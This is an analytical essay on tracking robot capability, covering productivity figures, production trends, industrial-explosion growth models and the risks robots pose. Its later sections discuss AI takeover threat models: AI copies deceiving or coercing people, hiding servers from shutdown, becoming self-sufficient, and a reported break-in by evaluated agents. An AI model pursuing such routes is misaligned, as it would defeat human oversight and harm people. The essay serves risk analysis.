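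Outside driving, robot makers mostly choose which figures to publish. Michael Tam, an executive at the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity, but only on specific tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* (2026). If the figure describes speed while the robot is running, a 20-hour day would produce six to ten hours' worth of human work. If it already allows for charging and breakdowns, the output would be lower. UBTech has an interest in reporting a high number, but it is probably not exaggerating wildly, since it admits that the robot is at best half as productive as a person.

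Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that benchmarks can't show whether a robot is ready for work. He points out that a robot can have few collisions while relying on an engineer who keeps restarting it. A new site or a software update can also undo earlier results. He proposes that robotics papers include a short card listing setup time, human interventions, hours of teleoperation and other operating data, with "not measured" where researchers have no figure.

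Ando also suggests that researchers test the card by filling it in at the start of a pilot, checking whether it predicts later interventions and breakdowns, and changing the measures if it doesn't. He offers no results from such a test, so the card's value is still unproven.

This evidence is well worth collecting because only long use can establish the reliability that unattended work requires. But deployment data arrive late. California wrote its first rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and allowed driverless testing in 2018, and the large mileage totals came years after that. Customers also buy robots for jobs the robots can already do, so deployment data alone would not show a new skill until someone had turned it into a product. Monitoring therefore needs benchmarks to detect a new skill early and field records to confirm that the skill is reliable.

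### What robot sales show

Production counts are easier to get than work records. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates production in 2025 and the trend since 2022. The last column is calculated from the paper's doubling times.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
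| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

Denain and Rivière warn against concluding from the growth in humanoid production that humanoids are improving faster than other robots. Buyers mostly want humanoids for research or marketing, since most of the machines can't yet do much useful work. A humanoid that a university buys to study walking adds as much to the count as one that works in a factory. Production also started from a small base. Doubling every six months for three years multiplies production by 64, which implies only about 250 humanoids in 2022, when a few large orders could have changed the growth rate.

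Lower prices can raise sales without any gain in skill. Chinese manufacturers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, more than 90% below the price of Boston Dynamics' robots. A factory can also make its robot arms more skilled without buying new ones, by installing a better policy. Arms have the slowest growth in the table, yet they do far more productive work than humanoids.

Sales would be more informative if manufacturers reported who bought the robots and why. A factory that tries ten humanoids and then orders 500 more has probably found them useful. Quadruped sales are somewhat better evidence than humanoid sales, because customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

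### Counting a country's robot labour

One proposal would have governments publish an estimate of robot labour alongside their employment statistics. For each type of robot, statisticians would multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

robot labour = number of robots × hours each works per year × output per hour relative to a person.

If all 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 worked 4,000 hours a year at 50% of human output, the top of UBTech's range, they would do the work of 16,000 people working 2,000 hours each. This estimate is generous, since most of them do no productive work. Hannover Messe cites the International Federation of Robotics' estimate that 4,664,000 industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2024. On the same assumptions, those robots would do the work of about 4.7 million people.

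Humanoids would therefore make up about 0.3% of the total. Doubling their output per hour would barely change it, so a monitor would need separate figures for each type of robot. The total would also depend heavily on a guess about how an industrial arm's average output compares with a person's. An arm may be slower than a person at one job and much faster at another, and assuming an average of 150% of a person's output instead of 50% would triple the estimate for arms.

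A count of robots could help a government plan for changes in employment, but improvements in their skills would show up mainly in output per hour and in the range of jobs they do. Employers would have to measure both, whereas a count needs only sales records.

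## Why robot capability matters for economic growth

Robots do only a small share of the world's physical work, so a modest improvement in their skills would barely change how much the world produces. Some researchers argue that robots able to do nearly all physical work could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants that robots need, and that physical output might then double within about a year or less. These researchers call this an industrial explosion. This possibility is a reason to track robot skill long before it affects production statistics.

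### The argument from labour to growth

Suppose the owner of a washing-machine factory with 100 workers builds an identical factory next door but hires nobody. The new factory produces nothing. One owner can hire workers away from other firms, but a whole country has only so many workers, so it gains little by building ever more factories. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. His argument has three steps:

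1. The number of workers limits physical output, however many machines an economy has.
2. Robots that can do the workers' jobs remove this limit, because factories can make robots but not people.
3. The economy can then put much of its output into more robots and factories, which produce still more output, and growth compounds.

Standard growth theory holds that rich economies need new ideas to keep growing, but it assumes that nobody can manufacture workers. An economy that can build capable robots as workers could grow by copying what it already has, without further inventions.

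The work that matters most for growth is construction, machining and assembly. Binder points out that robot doctors, lawyers and babysitters would not affect how fast a robot economy could grow. Epoch AI's 14 graded tasks include no construction or machining. A robot's skill at folding laundry is only indirect evidence that robots could build a factory.

### Growth before robots are capable

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system watch the job and give advice in real time, while other systems plan the work of the whole factory. The note estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold:

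- about 2 times from more productive workers
- about 3 times from better-run firms
- about 2 times from extra manual workers, as AI takes over office jobs

These factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to 10. They probably overlap, because a well-run firm's high output partly reflects its good workers. The factor of 3 compares top firms with the average. But in Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and AI could plausibly close only about a third of the spread between factories. Using 1.5 instead of 3 cuts the total to sixfold. The extra workers would also need extra machines, which take time to build. Even a doubling would be a huge change, though, since an economy growing at 2.5% a year needs 28 years to double.

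This stage requires no capable robots, so robot tests would miss it. A monitor would have to test people instead, for example by measuring how much faster a novice repairs a factory machine with AI guidance than without it.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and Forethought estimates that the first doublings of self-reproducing robots would take about a year. One estimate is based on American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital, and skilled AI management might cut that time by half or more. The other estimate is based on a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to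 build new factories would lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper engineering and management would reduce it to about one. The note's appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

Robots should also become cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate of the robot stock to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, a 64-fold increase would take four and a half years, instead of six at a constant growth rate.

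In the third stage, very small machines build almost anything and their numbers double in days or weeks. This estimate is much more speculative than the others and relies on comparisons with animals such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days.

### The growth rate of a one-sector economy

Binder also compares what capital produces with what it costs, but he does so for the whole economy and subtracts the materials that production uses up. For example, imagine an economy that makes a single good, which serves as material, machine and robot. Let a be the amount of the good used as material for each unit of output, k the capital needed to make one unit a year, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year.

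If the economy makes X units a year and grows at a rate g, it uses aX as materials and δkX to replace worn-out capital, and it needs gkX of new capital to grow. If nobody consumes anything, these uses add up to the whole output:

X = aX + δkX + gkX.

Dividing by X and solving for the growth rate gives

g = (1 − a) / k − δ.

Suppose $100 of yearly output uses up $50 of materials and energy and requires $80 of capital, a tenth of which wears out each year. After materials and $8 of replacements, $42 is left for new capital. The economy grows by 42/80, or 52.5% a year, and doubles in ln 2 / 0.525 years, about 16 months.

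Today, workers might receive $30 of that output as wages and spend most of it on themselves. Extra capital would also stand idle without extra workers. Replacing the workers with robots costs little in this calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and replaces about four people who each cost $70,000 a year. Robots would therefore cost about ten cents for each dollar of yearly wages they replace, adding only $3 to the $80 of capital.

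| Change to the example | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 16 months |
| Add $3 of robots | 50% | 17 months |
| Make those robots ten times as expensive | 35% | 23 months |
| Run all machines twice as many hours (k = 0.4) | 115% | 7 months |
| New capital starts work half a year late | 42% | 20 months |
| People consume half of the $42 | 26% | 32 months |

(With the delay, the capital that starts work today dates from half a year ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy g = 0.525 × e^(−0.5g), which gives 0.42.)

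The number of hours that machines run matters most here, because it determines how much each dollar of capital produces.

### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

A real economy makes many goods. Steelmakers need electricity and ore, machine builders need steel, and builders of power plants need machines. The U.S. government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, and related tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s. For many industries, the equation above becomes

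x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists each industry's output and the tables A, D and B give the materials, replacements and capital that each industry needs from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate.

Binder applied this method to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of these industries and shows how the result changes as he adds costs one at a time. The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from his growth rates.

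| Costs included | Plants run their current hours | Plants run around the clock, with normal maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and capital only, with free labour | 14 | 10 |
| Add robots and computers | 15 | 11 |
| Add costlier mining and fossil fuels | 16 | 12 |
| Add construction delays | 18 | 14 |
| Add consumption, using a standard model of saving | 36 | 26 |

The last row shows how much the doubling time depends on consumption. In his essay, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. Reinvesting half roughly halves the growth rate, so his figure implies about ten months with full reinvestment. His estimate therefore appears to leave out construction delays, and including them would give a doubling time closer to 28 months.

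Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest more than half, because any that consumed more would soon fall behind their rivals. A reader of the series objected that an economy under human control can't grow faster than people's demand for goods. Other readers replied that arms races have no such limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumer demand might last for three or four doublings of output.

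The essay also claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not slow growth significantly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months when plants run around the clock. Growth would still be far faster than in any economy so far, but the slowdown is not negligible.

Resources could slow growth too. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's oil. An economy that ran on solar power with batteries, or on nuclear power, would double in 17 to 18 months instead of 11, not counting construction delays. One reader thought advanced chips might be the bottleneck, since few factories can make them and new ones take years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats chips as a small share of the capital needed, but its author conceded in reply that he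 had not looked at the question in detail and that his data could hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry.

Other assumptions probably make the growth estimate too low. Today's factories include offices, canteens and vehicle cabs that robots would not need. They also use methods that save labour because workers are expensive. A 1940s steel mill used more workers but less capital per ton of steel, and cheap robots would make that approach attractive again. After adjusting for these differences, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with full reinvestment. Several of the adjustments rest on rough guesses about how cheaply firms could build shorter-lived equipment, so this range is less reliable than the one-year figure.

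### Starting from today's economy

Those rates apply only once the economy has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output today to about 17%, and construction from about 5% to about 20%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift with 71 broader sectors and uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the economy's size.

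In the model, if the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to start work, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years. The model assumes a single planner chooses the best investments for the whole economy, so real investors would probably be slower. But investors may begin to shift towards robots and automated factories before full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

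National output would therefore be a late signal of better robots. Machinery and metal production would rise sooner, within months in the model, but still after the improvement in robots that caused the rise.

### Whether AI that does remote work can run robots

Binder assumes that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He argues that remote work already includes real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move. He adds that hardware is not the main obstacle. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today.

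The PhAIL bin-picking tests partly support his view. People steering the robot arm worked about five times faster than the best policy controlling the same arm, so better control alone could close that gap.

Current general-purpose models fall far short of this. They failed most of their attempts in the RoboColosseum tests, and they are too slow to control a legged robot in real time. But current models can't do every remote job either, so their failures do not refute the assumption. A slow but very capable model could also train a fast policy to control the robot's movements, and supervise that policy.

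Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job. If "every remote job" includes it, an AI that can do every remote job can steer robots by definition, and the open question is how soon AI will meet that definition. An AI system might do all the remote work that companies now pay for, such as accounting and programming, and still be a poor robot operator. A monitor could test this by giving the AI the same cameras and controls that a human operator uses and comparing their speeds. Without such a test, it would be risky to infer robot skill from skill at office work.

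The hardware also limits speed. In the PhAIL tests, people controlling the robot arm worked at a quarter of the speed they reached with their own hands. If other robots were equally slow, the economy would need four times as many robots as Binder assumes. If they also had to stop half the time, as some humanoids do because their motors overheat, it would need eight times as many. Both cases fall within his tenfold-cost calculation, so slow robots would delay growth but not prevent it.

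### Tasks that resist automation

Robots might learn to do most physical jobs but not all of them. In that case, Binder argues, workers freed from automated tasks could do the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, and each task took the same amount of labour, moving everyone to that task would give it 20 times as much labour. Output could then grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers again. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

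| Share of work that still needs people | Most that output can grow | Doublings before labour runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1 in 5 | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 times | 1 |

This calculation depends on people being able to change jobs. If the remaining task were repairing high-voltage equipment, a retired shop assistant could not take it over without training, and output would be limited by the number of trained electricians. AI instruction might shorten the training but probably would not eliminate it.

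Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links restrain growth because, when production needs every task, the tasks that improve slowest hold back total output. Their preliminary figures suggest that, in American private business since 1950, workers' productivity and general efficiency together changed by about −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers did. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation has helped growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

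Their history is about how much an economy gets from its workers and machines, whereas Binder describes an economy that adds more and more of both. Past productivity growth therefore doesn't rule out his result. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks will resist automation and for how long. If robots could do 80% of physical work, output could rise at most fivefold, compared with a hundredfold if they could do 99%. A monitor would need to know which necessary tasks robots still can't do at all, because an average success rate across tasks would not reveal this difference.

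### How quickly factories could build the robots

Even if robots became capable overnight, companies would still have to manufacture them. Denain and Rivière estimated that if demand suddenly became enormous, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with ample money, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimated that converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months.

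They found that most parts would not limit production. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras now made. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal. If humanoid makers bought the entire supply, there would be enough of each type for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. Dexterous hands would need many more small reducers.

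Historical emergencies show how much production can speed up. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière found that the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. But even in wartime, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

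They then imagined a jump in demand at the end of 2027 and estimated yearly production rates for the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Extrapolating from the historical cases alone gave 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower range in the table is probably the better guide, because it allows for the time it takes to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take only about 40,000 people and running them 40,000 to 120,000, so labour would not be the main limit.

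These figures give an estimate of how long a monitor would have to react. In China, a new factory would produce its first robots at least six to nine months after a decision to expand, and reaching millions of humanoids a year would take about three years. A yearly test would detect a change six months late on average, by which point most of the time before the first new factories opened would have passed.

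The real interval could be shorter because investors might build factories before robots are good enough, hoping they soon will be. Denain and Rivière also assumed that ordinary human managers ran the expansion, and they left out robots that help build robots, which would speed up the later stages. The delay does not apply to machines that customers already own. Suitable robots could receive a better control policy as a software update, although most installed factory arms would first need cameras.

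### From a demonstration to a product

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a lab demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Engineers need that time to learn how a method fails when it runs unsupervised. Understanding AI, which quotes him, compares today's robots with the self-driving cars of the mid-2010s. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade after the early predictions, Waymo's taxis operate in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

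Some failures appear only after long use. Several robots from Agility Robotics began to fall over when they crouched because, over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent until a cable came loose. Testing 1,000 new robots for a day would not have revealed this, though it would reveal many software errors. Better AI could help engineers find such a fault once it appeared, but it could not make parts age faster.

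Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He thinks capable AI workers would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine, because a company could tell them what to do. That seems plausible if AI can learn a new job as a person does, but today's robots usually need training and setup for each site. Brooks's ten-year rule of thumb comes from a period when engineers had to build each application separately, so it is good evidence about current robots but weaker evidence about more general ones.

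Deploying a robot also costs more than buying it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that does $30 worth of work every hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. But according to Understanding AI, the purchase price has usually been well under half the total cost of deployment. If it were a third, the total would be $90,000. If the robot also worked at a quarter of human speed, it would need 12,000 hours, or about 16 months, to pay for itself. Many companies would still buy it, but the investment boom would be much slower than a six-week payback suggests. Setup time and the cost of each new installation would therefore be better indicators of the pace of adoption than robot prices.

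Regulation could add further delays. Binder doubts that it could stop the process, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. His argument is weaker for short delays, and a few years could matter to a government that wanted time to prepare.

### Why economists expect much slower growth

Most economists who study AI expect economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Economists' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses, possible shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

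They also asked people to suppose rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, robots can assist in any home or factory in the world, as cheaply and reliably as people, and AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years.

The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so slow adoption could explain part of the low forecast. Robots that "assist" in a factory are also less capable than robots that run it without people. The forecasts concern GDP, whereas Binder calculates physical output, because mass production by robots would make goods much cheaper and change the prices used to calculate GDP. This last difference can't explain the whole gap. If manufactured goods made up a fifth of spending and their output doubled in a year, that alone would raise real GDP by more than 10%.

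Other estimates range widely. Karger and colleagues report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Binder objects that this kind of estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, so it is of little use for predicting growth in a world with capable robots. At the other end, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

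Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Better robot tests would therefore not settle the dispute. Records from heavily automated factories would help more, especially factories that make machinery. If such a factory, with few human workers, produced enough within a year to pay for its own equipment, materials and repairs, that would support Binder's estimate. If it took five years, or if people still did a large share of the work, the economists' forecasts would look more reasonable.

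## Why robot capability matters for risk

Some dangers that people associate with robots already exist with today's clumsy machines, while others would arise only if robots became far more skilled, for example able to run a factory without people. A benchmark of robot skill can give early warning only of the dangers that grow with skill.

### Accidents, hijacked robots, weapons and laboratories

Most legged humanoids fall over if their leg motors stop because of overheating, a flat battery or a worn part. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a walking robot fall. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases up to about 530 joules if it falls flat, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres.

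Companies reduce the danger by restricting where their robots operate and who is near them. According to Understanding AI, Agility keeps its deployed humanoids in enclosures away from workers, and plans to let them out once they can slow down or stop when someone comes close. 1X designed its home robot to be light and yielding, but still excludes families with young children from this year's test programme. More capable robots would not necessarily cause fewer accidents, because they may spend more time near people. If robots fell half as often per hour but spent ten times as many hours near people, falls near people would rise fivefold.

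A robot needs almost no skill to be hijacked. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that in 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around people's homes and shouted insults through their speakers. Such security holes do not depend on a robot's strength or skill, but the harm a hijacker could do grows with both.

Autonomous weapons have also arrived without dexterous robots. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack targets without a data link to an operator. The panel did not make clear whether any drone had killed someone while operating without that link. Such a weapon has to fly and recognise a target, so tests of how well robots handle objects would not have predicted its development.

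Automated laboratories depend more on handling. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots that mix, heat and analyse powders made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, their developers reported in 2023. Other chemists argued that none of the compounds were new. Such laboratories could let someone run dangerous experiments without skilled staff. At present the robots need a room laid out for them, which limits who can use them. A robot that could work at an ordinary bench would remove that limit.

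### How AI systems depend on people

A loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, would be far worse than any of these. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, asks when AI systems could survive such a conflict on their own in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would have to repair the power supply and replace worn-out equipment. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and put up buildings.

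A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. Power plants need operators and spare parts, and graphics processors last only about five to seven years and depend on one of the world's most complicated supply chains for replacements. An AI with long-term aims therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working. Robots that could do this work would remove that reason, so robot capability affects whether an AI takeover could last.

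Hardly anyone disputes that AI depends on people today. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI agrees, though neither had calculated the number. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats this dependence as an opportunity, because responders could contain a runaway system by cutting off its data centres, networks, robots, production or power.

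The dependence could shrink without better robots. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the most capable systems need expensive chips from one dominant supplier and large data centres that use a lot of power and cooling, but that more efficient AI would depend on them less. Some people who worry about takeover think that a small remnant would be enough to start again, such as a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen very capable robots. Sceptics reply that such machines would break down within months without the rest of industry to supply parts.

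The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. AI Impacts acknowledges this and adds that an AI without long-term aims would have less reason to seek power. That is somewhat reassuring, but an AI with long-term aims could still overestimate its ability to manage alone. One reader objected that the post overlooks partial solutions because it never imagines an AI actively trying to solve these problems.

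### Whether capable robots would end the dependence

Skilled robots would not be enough, because someone would also have to put them to work throughout the supply chain. If people still built and maintained the power plants, even very capable AI systems might struggle to replace those workers in time. Cotra doubts that this gap between capability and deployment would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers would profit from automating their own operations.

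Lee doubts that the robots will be good enough soon. He considers today's humanoids far behind the human body in touch, balance, energy efficiency and durability, while Cotra thinks their main weakness is control. Lee also argues that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems would learn the rest by trial and error.

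AI Impacts sees a safeguard in the fact that an AI could not be sure it had these skills without practising them, since people would notice an AI running its own chip plant much more easily than they would notice it lying. But if Cotra is right about the profits, the AI would not have to practise in secret, because its owners would put it in charge of the plant and nobody would regard that as a warning.

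The number of people AI systems still need may matter more than the date they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks that once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain a takeover. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. If AI systems need 20 million people today, automating 99% of that work would leave 200,000, and getting down to 2,000 would take 99.99%. An expanding AI population would need more people. Lee also points out that the remaining jobs are scattered, with one person needed at a particular mine in Chile and another needed to climb a particular telephone pole.

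Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They differ partly because Cotra gives more weight to a route that no robot benchmark would detect, in which very intelligent AI bypasses ordinary robots by directing laboratory work and developing tiny machines that reproduce themselves.

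### Acting through people and existing machines

AI's dependence on human labor protects people better against extinction than against losing control. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. Lee believes that a society where AI makes all the decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

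Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the fullest case that AI could defeat humanity without bodies of its own, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and recruit people with promises, deception or threats. These human allies could rent property and servers for them, where the copies would be safe from shutdown and could operate or build military equipment. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

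The conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions: that the copies match people at all remote work, and that they cooperate with one another against humanity. Karnofsky assumes cooperation deliberately and leaves the question of motive to other essays. He accepts that people's ability to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large AI population to find a way around it. If he is right, weak robots would offer little protection against a takeover.

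There is already evidence that AI can do damage without a body. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents during a security evaluation in July 2026. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. But the break-in is weak evidence about a lasting takeover, because the agents did not have to hold out for years against people trying to stop them.

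Persuasion is harder to judge. In a discussion on Understanding AI, one reader doubted that people are a safe barrier between software and the physical world, because conspiracy theories regularly move crowds to act. Another replied that true believers drive such movements, and asked whether software could start a movement from nothing. Hiring people for ordinary jobs would be easier than persuading them to join a cause, because workers would not need to know who employed them.

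People could also lose control without any attack and without capable robots. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies and militaries that adopt AI to keep pace with rivals until they can't remove it without risking collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about hospitals, finance and logistics. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed changeovers would reduce that danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at several levels, so people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence.

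The two views predict different things. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people the chain needs. If that number fell only where robots improved, robot skill would be a good guide to the danger. If it fell because AI needed less hardware, or because AI could direct untrained people through skilled jobs, robot tests would miss much of the change. Karnofsky's case would look stronger if, in controlled trials, AI agents could earn money, hire people for physical jobs and keep a copy of themselves running, hidden from investigators searching for it. Repeated failures by otherwise very capable agents would count against his case.

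Lee and Cotra also described evidence about robots that would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands remained poor. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Capable robots could shift power even if AI systems never turn against people. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A small country with automated industry could also field more firepower than a much more populous one without it. A two-year lead would mean four times the production if output doubles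 every year, and about 1.8 times if it doubles every 28 months.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) made the comparison with oil states earlier. It describes elections and oversight boards that still exist in form while AI systems carry out policy that few citizens can follow or criticise. As a remedy, *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to serve citizens.

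The comparison with oil states is weaker than these works suggest. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't.

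Citizens' leverage probably wouldn't decline steadily from the start. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* predicts that early automation will raise wages in the jobs that AI can't yet do, many of them manual. Workers in those jobs could become more powerful until robots can replace them. Replacing soldiers and police matters most, because a ruler who relies on them has to worry that they will refuse orders.

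In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the possibility that authoritarian states have an advantage in building automated industry, and could lose the race to develop advanced AI but still win the industrial one. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects that by the time people can add nothing to AI production, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to. Binder does not consider any of these outcomes inevitable, since machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals.

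### What developers' safety rules cover

The table shows where physical capability appears in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI and in the EU's code of practice.

| Document | Main risk areas | Physical capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Robotics is an example of a research field, with no current evaluation |
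| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not among the areas OpenAI announced |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The same four as in the row above | Control of physical systems is on a list of capabilities to consider, with no threshold |

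Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to setting a threshold for robotics. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Because the threshold concerns research, a model could cross it by designing better robots, but not merely by steering a robot arm as well as a person. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research and not robotics, partly because it considers AI research "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains".

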